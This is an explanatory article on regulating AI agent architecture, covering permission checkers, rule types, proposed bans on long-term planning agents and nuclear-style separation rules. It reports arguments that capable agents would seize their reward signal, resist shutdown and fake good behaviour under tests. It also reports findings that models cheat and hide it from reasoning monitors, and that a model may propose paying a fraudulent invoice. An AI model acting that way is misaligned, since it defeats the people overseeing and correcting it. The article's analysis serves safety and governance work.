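# Legal rules on how AI systems are built, connected and changed

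## What a rule on AI system architecture would regulate

Governments regulate how some dangerous products are built, as well as the harm those products do. Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to satisfy an aviation authority that its parts work safely together, and many later design changes need further approval. Nuclear reactors and medical devices come under comparable regimes. Most AI systems do not, although the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, draws heavily on EU product-safety law. Such regimes are difficult to extend to AI because some parts of an AI system, unlike valves and wing spars, are produced by training on data and have no complete written specification of what they do.

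The question has become more practical because AI systems now take actions as well as produce answers. An AI agent is a system that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out through other software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the use of outside tools, such as databases and web browsers, as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority published guidance on agents in November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator was mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing at speed and scale. EU law has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on them as preliminary in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*.

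### An agent that pays invoices

The example agent is a small invented system that pays a company's suppliers. A language model reads incoming invoices and proposes payments. A permission checker, which a programmer wrote in ordinary code, compares each proposal with a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit, then approves or refuses it. A payment tool sends approved payments to the bank, and a log records every proposal, decision and payment.

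Suppose a supplier on the list sends an invoice for €1,200. The model proposes the payment, the checker finds that the supplier's account is on the list and the amount is under the limit, and the bank receives the instruction. If a fraudster then sends a copy of this invoice with a note that the supplier has changed banks, the model may well propose a payment to the new account. However convincing the note is, the checker refuses the payment because the new account is not on the list.

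Some existing systems work in roughly this way. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents in which the model's proposed actions never execute directly. A permission engine allows each tool call, denies it or sends it for confirmation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to control a model while it is in use, defines the general technique as a declared policy on which actions are allowed, under what conditions and with what limits on their details. It counts four vendors with products in this area, but much of what it lists for them is narrower than a permission check. These features ensure that a proposed call has the right fields filled in the right way, which does not prevent a correctly formatted call from sending money to a fraudster.

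The model, the checker, the payment tool and the log are each a *component*, a separately identifiable part of the system, and they may well come from different firms. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, addresses this for "high-risk" systems, a class that depends mainly on what a system is for. The provider of such a system is the firm that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

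An *interface* is the defined boundary at which one component passes data or commands to another. The interface between the model and the checker might accept only a supplier number, an amount, a currency and an invoice number. It would have no field for an argument that the limit should not apply this once. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends declared formats like this because they turn a model's free text into objects that other software can check.

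The *architecture* consists of the components, the connections between them and what may pass along each connection. This definition is a little wider than the one used in EU law. For high-risk systems, the documentation list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to explain how software components "build on or feed into each other", and separately how the system interacts with outside hardware and software. For the example agent, the outside connection matters most, because a mistake causes a loss when it reaches the bank.

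The language model is a *learned component*, and it differs from the other three in a way that affects almost every legal technique. A programmer wrote the checker, so if the limit is €5,000, an inspector can read the line of code containing that figure, test it with a payment of €5,001 and trace a failure back to it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) makes the same point about aircraft autopilots, which are highly complex but still consist of rules that people wrote down. A model's output is determined by its weights, a very large set of numbers. A learning algorithm processes training data and adjusts the weights until the output scores well on some objective, such as predicting the next word. The model's behaviour is spread over those weights, so no line corresponds to a requirement such as "do not propose the same payment twice". The company can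 include that sentence in the model's instructions, but how the model responds to them also depends on the weights. Further training aimed at one behaviour can also affect others. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on examples of insecure computer code, after which it also advised a user unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. A specification for a learned component therefore cannot rely on matching each requirement to a line of code and has to take some other form.

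An *approved baseline* is the exact version and configuration of a system that somebody assessed, against which later changes are compared. For the example agent, it would include the model version, the instructions to the model, the checker's code and the payment tool's permissions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* advises developers to record hashes of prompts, policies and tool versions so that engineers can replay what an agent did. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different value. The same record would let an inspector confirm that the system in use is the one that was assessed. The supplier list is harder to classify because it changes every week and determines who can receive money. Including it in the baseline would make every new supplier a change to an approved system, but leaving it out would mean the provider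 needs some other control over who edits it.

### Connection, proof and change

A legal rule about an AI system can specify which components may connect to which, what the provider must show before the system is used, and what the provider may change afterwards.

For the example agent, the main question about connections is whether the model can reach the bank without going through the checker. What the model may read also matters. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) says that an update that gives an agent a new data source or a new action can change its legal position even if the product's purpose stays the same. An assistant that explains household spending may later start to recommend loans, and its provider may then need authorisation as a credit broker.

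The EU term for showing compliance before use is *conformity assessment*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, describes it as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The Act also defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. UK regulators have taken a similar approach without a new statute. In a joint letter of November 2026, described by Legal 500, they told ministers that they expect firms to meet the applicable requirements before launching a personal agent and to assess later product changes against those requirements.

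The answers depend on one another. An approval given in March gives little assurance if the provider is allowed to replace the model in April without telling anyone. Judging whether the April version differs in a way that matters requires a record of the March version and a description of how the model's output reaches the bank.

### Design, performance and process rules

In 2018, the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and engineering, published a study of safety regulation in high-hazard industries. Its chapter on rule types, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, defines a regulation as a binding command, as opposed to a voluntary guideline. The chapter classifies regulations by whether they prescribe a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the problem as a whole.

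A *design rule* prescribes a means for one contributor by requiring the builder to build in a stated way. The National Academies' examples include a particular type of valve and a specified grade of steel for a pipeline. For the example agent, a design rule might read: "No payment may reach the bank except through the permission checker."

A *performance rule* sets a result and leaves the method open, as when a building's owner must demonstrate that all occupants can get out within a designated time. The version for the agent could be: "Of the payments the system makes in a year, no more than one in 100,000 may go to the wrong payee or be for the wrong amount." (The figure is only an illustration.)

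A *process rule* requires the firm to follow and document a procedure, usually one that makes its managers study the whole problem. Such a rule might read, "Before release, and again after any change of model, the provider shall identify the ways the system could make a wrong payment, test its controls against each of them and record the results."

The names for these types of rule vary. The National Academies call process rules "macro-means" regulation. They are often called "management-based", but some professionals call them "performance-based". A single provision can also combine types, as when it requires people to wear protective equipment that has passed a fire test.

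Each type of rule has a weakness. Design rules are easy to verify, but they address the harm only indirectly and leave little room for a better method. A provider could satisfy the rule about the checker with one that passes everything. Performance rules address the harm more directly, but compliance is hard to measure. A thousand faultless test payments are very weak evidence that the error rate is as low as one in 100,000. Process rules suit cases where results are hard to measure, and they let the firm choose its own technology, but they require a regulator with enough expertise to judge the quality of a risk analysis.

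Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that process rules should be the main approach for AI. A regulator who fixes a design or a result in advance has to know which one is right, and they think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for that. Their example is a ban on racial variables in a model's inputs. The model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race, and the ban may hinder a developer trying to find and correct the bias. This seems a strong argument against uniform rules for general-purpose models. It is weaker against the rule about the permission checker, which a regulator can write without knowing how the model works. Coglianese and Crum also accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as AI-assisted braking that has to pass the ordinary test for brakes, and paying invoices is much closer to that kind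 of task than to open-ended conversation.

The law already contains design rules for AI. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*), which in effect means building in a log. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to some high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to the rest. An invoice-paying agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class. The Act as a whole applies to AI systems irrespective of their architecture, according to Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*. Whether law should stay technology-neutral in this way is disputed.

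The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection regulation that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would require something closer to the permission checker. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under Article 26, consumers first using software that concludes contracts for them would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or none. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and obtain confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. In effect, the law would require a check between proposal and purchase and specify one case in which the agent must wait for confirmation. The article would not cover the example agent, because it protects consumers and excludes financial services. Parliament and Council have yet to take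 positions on the proposal, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### What makes a rule enforceable

The choice among rule types should depend on how each would be enforced as well as on its theoretical merits. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) urges decision makers to pay close attention to the enforcement of each alternative. An enforceable rule needs a duty someone can state, a fact an inspector can observe and a consequence for breach.

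The rule that no payment may bypass the checker does well on the first two counts. It can be stated in one sentence, and an inspector can check compliance without assessing the model. The inspector can compare the company's bank statement with the log, and any payment on the statement without a matching "pass" from the checker is a breach. Matching records do not prove that no other route exists, so the inspector would also want to know which components hold the credentials that the bank accepts. If the software around the model has a copy, a second route exists even if nothing has used it yet.

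A rule that "the agent shall be trustworthy" gives an inspector nothing specific to check. Broad duties do have uses. American employers, for example, must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and the National Academies count this duty as a regulation. But it works mainly through the prospect of penalties after something has gone wrong.

An inspector also has to know that the system exists. Hadfield proposes that developers of the most advanced models register them with the government. Commercial buyers would have to check the registration or face penalties, much as employers must check that a new worker may lawfully work. The government could then quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

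Consequences vary. A companion proposal to the Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in large cross-border cases, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. By contrast, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain, it agreed with the data-protection regulator to monitoring and reporting that Legal 500 describes as voluntary. That arrangement may well produce useful facts, but it does not legally require Meta to monitor and report.

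Enforcement can also happen at different stages. Under *prior approval*, an authority or an outside body examines the system before release and can withhold permission. Under *self-declaration*, the provider assesses its own system and signs a statement that the system meets the law. Under *market surveillance*, authorities inspect systems already on sale or in use and can order them corrected or withdrawn. *Liability* makes the responsible firm pay after harm occurs.

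Liability needs the least administration, and it might address much of the harm the example agent could cause, since a company that loses money to a wrong payment can usually calculate the loss and seek compensation from whoever caused it. It is less effective where the harm is large or irreversible. The National Academies point out that firms may not believe they will have an accident, and that bankruptcy limits what they can pay if they do.

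## Rules that ban or require a type of AI system

Some researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and compensation is of little use when a harm is irreversible. They have therefore proposed laws that would ban some kinds of AI system or tightly limit what those systems may do. These are the strictest design rules because they apply before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous.

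Takayuki Osogami, Anthony Aguirre, and Michael Cohen and his co-authors all propose legislation. Eric Drexler proposes a design based on bounded AI services. It describes how engineers could build very capable AI without building the kind of agent that worries the others, and it would not be legally binding unless a legislature adopted it.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that the law should stop developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to favour the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed the register of advanced models.

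The main example is an agent produced by reinforcement learning, a method that gives a system a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts it to choose actions that bring more reward. Such an agent has to work out which situations produce reward. In a 2024 podcast interview with Jakub Kraus, Cohen warned that a capable agent would consider many hypotheses about where reward comes from, including that it would get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal itself. If the agent would lose little by testing this hypothesis, it has reason to try, and the hypothesis would turn out to be correct.

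The people running the system are then an obstacle, because they can withhold reward or switch the agent off. An agent that plans only a few minutes ahead would gain little by preventing this, but one that plans years ahead could gain a great deal. The chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent always has some use for more resources and control. Cohen's conclusion depends on the assumptions that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when doing so is worthwhile, and has some available course of action that would succeed in taking control.

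The same incentive gives the agent a reason to deceive its developers. If developers release only agents that pass a safety test, an agent that recognises the test does best by behaving well until its release. Giving a capable agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous because the agent may take it, but a simulated opportunity is informative only if the agent believes it is real. Cohen told Kraus that simulated tests could work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent able to recognise the simulation.

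The proposed law would ban the development of long-term planning agents above some level of capability and put strict controls on the resources needed to build them. In the abstract, Cohen and colleagues also list mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent unlawful development. Because testing may not reveal the dangerous capabilities, a regulator would infer them from the resources used in training. Cohen suggested in the interview that regulators should list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate what computing power and training methods could produce them. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt. Cohen expects the ban to catch some harmless agents, and he would relax it once researchers can show which agents are safe.

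*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) disputes that reinforcement learning necessarily produces reward-seeking systems. It argues that reward is part of the training process and that the trained system need not seek it, just as an exam can shape what a student learns without becoming the student's aim in life. The argument about testing still partly holds. If no safe test can distinguish a reward-seeking agent from a harmless one, a regulator must choose between banning some harmless agents and permitting a dangerous one. How much this matters depends on how likely the dangerous kind is, which the argument from incentives does not establish.

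### Whether the ban would cover current agents

In 2024, Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones. Developers used human ratings as a reward in training, but most of the chatbots' ability came from imitating human text. That description is out of date for many agents, which developers now also train with reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve writing code and operating software.

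The tasks agents can complete have become longer too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) projected that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take a human expert a full working week. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

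An agent trained this way meets the part of the definition about producing plans. Whether it prefers a plan because it expects good results is harder to establish, since nobody can determine this by inspecting its weights. A regulator could avoid the problem by looking at the training objective instead, and treating the agent as covered if the developer rewarded success at the end of long tasks.

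The phrase "over a long time horizon" is harder to apply because the definition gives no number. METR's measure does not supply one, since it counts the hours a person would need, and an agent may finish the same work much faster. Cohen's argument also depends on how far ahead the agent's reward extends. An agent whose reward ends when it finishes a piece of software has less reason to secure control of the world than one whose reward continues for years. A better legal test might be the period over which the training program adds up reward, which an inspector could find in the developer's code.

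On this reading, many current coding agents are at least borderline cases, and the capability threshold would decide whether they were legal. The usual proxy for capability is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A common estimate for a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cohen gave Kraus only a very rough idea of the threshold, with an exponent in the twenties or perhaps the thirties. That range runs from thresholds that would ban models firms have sold for years to thresholds that no existing model reaches.

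The example agent handles each invoice separately, so the finished system would probably fall outside the definition, but its language model might fall within it if the developer had also trained the model on very long tasks. A ban on development could then remove the model from the market, and the invoice company would lose it even though the permission checker limits what it can do. People who think the danger comes from the model itself will see this as the purpose of the ban, while those who think the danger depends on what the model can access will see it as a large and unnecessary loss.

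### Limits on how long an agent may act alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, shares the concern about extinction but thinks training compute is the wrong thing to measure. Much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation during use, when the agent may search through many possible plans before acting. Measuring that computation as well would not solve the problem, because agents can store results and reuse them later, several agents can work on one task in parallel, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

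Osogami would regulate the sequence of actions an agent takes without human intervention. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of *t* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the law would treat sequences of *t* actions as acceptable. After *t* actions, the agent would have to stop or continue under close human supervision. Osogami leaves the starting state of the world out of the rule because nobody can observe all of it, whereas the developer knows which actions the agent can take.

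A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a maximum length for unsupervised sequences of actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would decide whether to allow deployment. The limit could apply only to actions with outside effects, not to internal steps such as generating a word. For the example agent, the provider might count each payment as one action and ask to let the agent make 50 payments between human reviews.

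An inspector could verify this from the log. But no one could gather evidence about *all* shorter sequences by trying each one. An agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, and years of normal operation would cover a tiny fraction of them. A regulator would have to assume that the untested sequences resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful for an agent that searches for unusual plans.

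Deciding what counts as one action is also difficult. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes agents with direct access to code, file systems and command shells. Such an agent could write and run a program that performs 10,000 operations, and a developer might count that as a single step. Osogami argues that an agent is not yet fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to establish that each is safe. This position is consistent, but it would probably exclude most general-purpose coding agents. Osogami also has no solution for cases where separate agents produce a dangerous combination of actions without coordinating.

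For ordinary harms, the number of steps a system takes matters less than what each step can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes how independently a system operates from what it can change. A system with read-only access can run almost unattended because it cannot alter any official record, and a system with powerful and irreversible functions may be acceptable if a person directs it. If the example agent only searched for duplicate invoices, it could run all year without much risk. A version that makes payments could lose a large sum in its first step, so the checker's spending limit would protect the company better than a limit on the number of payments.

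A rule could still use autonomy as one condition among several. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent independently of how capable it is, and proposes certificates based on a five-level scale. If that is right, a legislature could require human approval for certain actions without banning the most capable models.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

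Aguirre's proposal applies the heaviest rules to systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. A system with only two of these properties would face lighter rules. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, his examples are a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a capable general system that is "passive", meaning it can do little on its own initiative.

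Aguirre would rely mainly on liability at first, because he thinks detailed regulation would take too long. Developers and operators of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a claimant could recover the whole loss from any one responsible firm. In some cases, individuals would face criminal liability. A firm could return to ordinary fault-based liability by presenting a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It could argue, for instance, that the system is weak, narrow or passive. Courts could also order a halt to activities that endanger the public.

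Aguirre expects that many firms would respond by not building such systems until they could control them. But he says liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale harm, so he would add licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems, and caps on computation. The initial caps would be 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. Security features in the chips could enforce the caps, for example by permitting a fixed amount of computation and then requiring a new authorisation.

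The three properties are matters of degree, unlike the compute caps, which are precise. A firm might also sell a capable general model as a passive product and leave its customers to connect the tools that make it autonomous. The example agent's provider connects a language model to a payment tool in this way, although the checker keeps the resulting system fairly narrow. Joint liability would discourage this to some extent, since the model's developer could not be sure that its customer would pay for any harm. But the developer's liability would then depend on an architecture that another firm chose, and the developer might reasonably want contractual control over what its customers connect.

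### Bounded services and the objection from general capability

Drexler's alternative is to obtain very capable AI from a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. One service might translate documents, another might design a component and a third might look for faults in the design. Together they could provide general capabilities, including the ability to develop new services. Agents would be among the products of such a system, but the system would not itself have to be a single agent pursuing its own long-term goal. A law could adopt this design by requiring providers to separate certain functions and to restrict what passes between them. (A stricter version would require a formal proof that an action meets its specification before the system carries it out.)

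Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in 2022 that splitting a system into services either leaves out the core of intelligence or puts it inside one of the services. If the core is left out, he argued, the services will be too weak to matter. Otherwise, one service has enough general capability to bring back the whole problem of controlling an advanced AI, and the boundaries around it may not hold.

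In his report, Drexler argues that engineers build large systems by combining parts with different roles, disputing the premise that they start with a unitary intelligence and partition it. He adds that a part can have broad knowledge and still have a narrow task. His main example is a translation system, which improves as it learns more about the world but whose job is still to translate. Drexler also argues that restricting a component's resources and information can constrain what it does even if its internal workings are opaque. In the report's headings, he describes this approach as mitigating control problems without solving them, and warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

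Language models have since given Soares's objection some support. The model in the example agent reads invoices, but it can probably also write software, argue about law and plan a project. Its general capability is in one component, as he predicted, and calling that component an invoice service doesn't change what it could do with other connections. Drexler's argument depends on whether the restrictions at the component's boundary hold. They are quite likely to hold for a model that can propose only a supplier number and an amount. They are less certain to hold for a much more capable model, especially if people rely on its advice when deciding what to connect next.

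### Competition between agents and tools

A common economic objection to all these restrictions is that agents will outcompete tools. A tool that only gives advice must wait for a person to act, so a firm that lets an agent act directly can work faster and at lower cost. A developer who chooses the safer design may then lose customers to one who builds agents.

One of Cohen's own designs illustrates the drawback. In the interview with Kraus, he described an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and receives reward only for what happens during the session. If someone presses the button to open the door, the session ends before the door opens. Nothing outside the room can affect the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence anything outside. Cohen accepted that such an agent could not deal with the economy at high speed, and Kraus replied that businesses would by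 default build AI without the constraint.

Drexler thinks the pressure is weaker for strategic decisions. A company saves money if software pays its invoices, but gains much less by letting the software choose the company's aims. This distinction seems useful, although a series of routine decisions can add up to a strategic one, as when an agent gradually moves most purchases to a single supplier.

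If a binding rule requires every firm in a market to use a permission checker, none loses business to a competitor that saves money by leaving it out. Binding rules also partly answer Soares's later objection to Drexler, that systems without internal divisions would advance faster and cause a catastrophe before the divided systems could help. This objection is strong against a voluntary design standard, but weaker against an enforceable law that prohibits the undivided systems.

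Such a law would have to apply wherever developers could move. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that a firm can usually evade a local ban by moving, so it calls for an international agreement that includes at least the United States and China. Aguirre thinks governments could verify compliance because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Relocation is a much smaller problem for the rule about the permission checker, because the payments have to pass through a bank. A country could require its banks to refuse instructions that lack the checker's approval, wherever the model runs.

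### A requirement to keep reasoning readable

A narrower design rule would permit capable agents but require them to reason in text that people can read. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a person or another program can check those steps for plans to cheat or evade controls. The rule would prohibit developers from training a model to reason in vectors of numbers instead, which might be more efficient but would leave no readable steps to check.

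Developers' findings suggest that readable reasoning is useful but unreliable. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints about the correct answer to the questions they gave models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

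An inspector could check fairly easily whether a model passes text or vectors from one step to the next, but it would be much harder to check whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its decision. The OpenAI result suggests adding a process rule that developers must not penalise a model for what its reasoning reveals. Their training records would show whether they had complied. For the example agent, such text might help an investigator understand why the model proposed a fraudulent payment, but the checker should still ignore it.

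### Technology-neutral law

These proposals conflict with the common view that law should regulate risks and leave the choice of technology to firms. The EU's AI Act mostly follows that view and has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the Act's existing rules already address, in principle, the risks of tool use and multi-step planning, although applying them to agents takes separate analysis. A technology-neutral rule does not need to be amended each time developers adopt a new method, and it gives firms little reason to redesign or rename a product just to escape a category.

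Relabelling is a serious problem for several of the proposed restrictions. Cohen's exemption for systems that imitate people would encourage developers to describe a model as an imitator even after substantial reinforcement learning. A law that restricted "agents" would encourage suppliers to call them "workflow automation". A definition based on function is harder to avoid. For example, a rule covering any software that can instruct a bank to make a payment would apply whatever the supplier called the software.

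Technical thresholds also become outdated. The AI Act departs from technological neutrality by presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators count FLOP because they cannot measure the danger directly. Osogami calls such thresholds arbitrary and cites an argument that they should change as data, training methods and architectures improve. Aguirre accepts that his proposed caps on computation would become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better algorithms might require lower caps or make computation largely irrelevant.

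A performance rule could avoid the ageing problem if somebody found a better measurement. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring three traits inside a language model: how rigidly it keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking for help and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They would train a *linear probe*, a simple statistical test, to detect each trait in the numbers the model computes as it works. Software could then adjust the trait by changing the model's internal state *h* at selected layers:

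*h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the direction in those numbers that corresponds to the trait, and *α* sets the size and sign of the change. A regulator could set maximum levels for particular industries and an absolute maximum for all agents, and could require tests before release.

In principle, such a ceiling would apply to future models however their developers built them. But Boddy and Joseph present a proposal rather than experimental results, and say it needs validation across different uses and architectures. The earlier work they build on used probes to find and adjust a model's representation of its user, such as the user's age or education. Goal persistence may not have an equally simple representation. Developers would also have an incentive to lower a model's probe readings, which might not lower its persistence. Until researchers have tested this, compliance with a precise legal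 limit on measured agency would be weak evidence that a model's agency is actually low.

General duties can also require particular designs. Data-protection law requires organisations to build privacy into their systems but doesn't prescribe an architecture. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), an organisation using an AI agent must therefore restrict by technical means what the agent can process, and cannot rely only on a policy of reviewing its decisions. The paper cites a decision that deploying AI without such restrictions breaches the organisation's duty. The organisation can choose which restrictions to use, but a regulator or court decides whether they are adequate. This leaves room for better designs, but a firm may not learn what the duty requires until somebody enforces it.

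Which approach is better depends largely on whether anyone can measure the harm safely and at reasonable cost. Wrong payments can be counted, so a performance rule is feasible for the example agent. A regulator can't safely let an advanced agent escape control to measure that harm, and Cohen's argument gives reasons to distrust simulated tests. For that risk, a design rule may be the only kind that can be enforced in advance. Its definitions should refer to facts in the developer's records, such as the training objective and the tools an agent can use, and the regulator should be able to revise its thresholds without new legislation.

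## How safety engineering regulates connections between components

When a component can fail dangerously, safety regulators usually restrict how it connects to the rest of the product rather than ban it. For example, a nuclear plant's control system adjusts the reactor during ordinary operation. US regulators assume this system will sometimes malfunction, so they require a protection system that can shut the reactor down, and they limit the connections between the two. In the example agent, the permission checker roughly corresponds to the protection system, and the language model to the control system.

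Aircraft and cars have comparable requirements, but the legal force of these requirements varies a good deal. Some are binding regulations. An *accepted means of compliance* is a method that the regulator has agreed will satisfy a regulation. A firm may use a different method if it can show that this also complies. A *voluntary standard* has no legal force of its own, but a customer may require it in a contract, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would do. It becomes law if a regulation names it and makes it mandatory, which is called incorporation by reference.

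### Separating protection from control in a reactor

The main US nuclear rules on connections are the General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50). These regulations set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Criterion 24, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, requires the protection system to be separate enough from the control systems that it still meets all its own requirements after any single control component fails. The same applies if a component that both systems share fails or is out of service. Any remaining interconnection must not significantly impair safety.

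Suppose four sensors measure the pressure in a reactor, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when any two of them read too high. The control system also uses one of the four. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure, so a single fault creates the danger and disables one of the sensors that should detect it. If another sensor fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. With only three sensors, the same two faults would leave one, and the shutdown would not happen. Criterion 24 therefore permits a shared sensor only if the design has enough others to make up for its failure.

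In *Non-Random Failures*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded shared sensors and "domino" sequences, in which one failure leads to the next, as safety concerns. It noted that the usual analysis of single failures could not predict the consequences or probabilities of such events.

Separation costs money, and the NRC does not require it for every reactor. Its guidance on non-power reactors, such as research reactors, starts from the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without a separate protection system. The NRC notes that high-power test reactors may be an exception. Legislators could also make a similar rule for AI depend on how much harm a system can do.

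### Surviving any single failure

Criterion 21 requires enough redundancy that no single failure causes the loss of the protection function. The definition of a single failure is wider than the name suggests, because several failures that result from one occurrence count as one. If a single power supply feeds two channels and fails, the designer has to assume that both channels are lost. (A channel is one complete path from a sensor to the shutdown signal.)

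The criterion also forbids taking a channel out of service if that would reduce the redundancy below the required minimum, unless the operator can show in some other way that the system is reliable enough. Engineers must be able to test each channel separately while the reactor is running. Criterion 23 requires the system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or becomes disconnected. For the example agent, the equivalent would be a payment tool that sends nothing when the checker is offline.

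A reviewer can check much of this from drawings. The reviewer assumes that one component has failed, follows the connections to see whether the shutdown signal still arrives, and repeats this for each component. Inspectors can compare the drawings with the installed wiring and review the channel test results. The method requires a complete list of components and the ways each one can fail.

Digital systems have made connections harder to trace, since a network cable can carry faults as well as data. The NRC's draft guide, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), calls for physical, electrical and data communications independence. A channel's ability to perform its safety function must not depend on data from another channel. The guide's example of a way to prevent unauthorised access is a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction.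 Because the device has no return path, an inspector can verify it without reading the software on either side.

### Which nuclear rules bind, and what is changing

The NRC has made IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, part of the law. Applications for new plants since 13 May 1999 have had to meet the 1991 edition, while older plants come under earlier standards or the terms of their own licences. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition. That edition has a new clause on *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several components that engineers had counted as independent. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would make only the clause's first sentence binding. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade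 or defeat a safety function. The methods in the rest of the clause would be guidance.

NRC regulatory guides describe accepted ways to comply with regulations. An applicant can use another method with enough evidence that it meets the regulation. Standards often cite other standards, and the NRC explains in the draft guide that these are mandatory only if a regulation also incorporates them, even when the NRC has adopted the standard that cites them.

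The regulations allow some departures. A plant can ask to use an alternative to IEEE 603 if the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety, or if compliance would cause hardship without a compensating benefit. In July 2026 the NRC went further by proposing *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. Applicants would instead justify each departure in the licence application, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions inefficient and unpredictable, and expected the Commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

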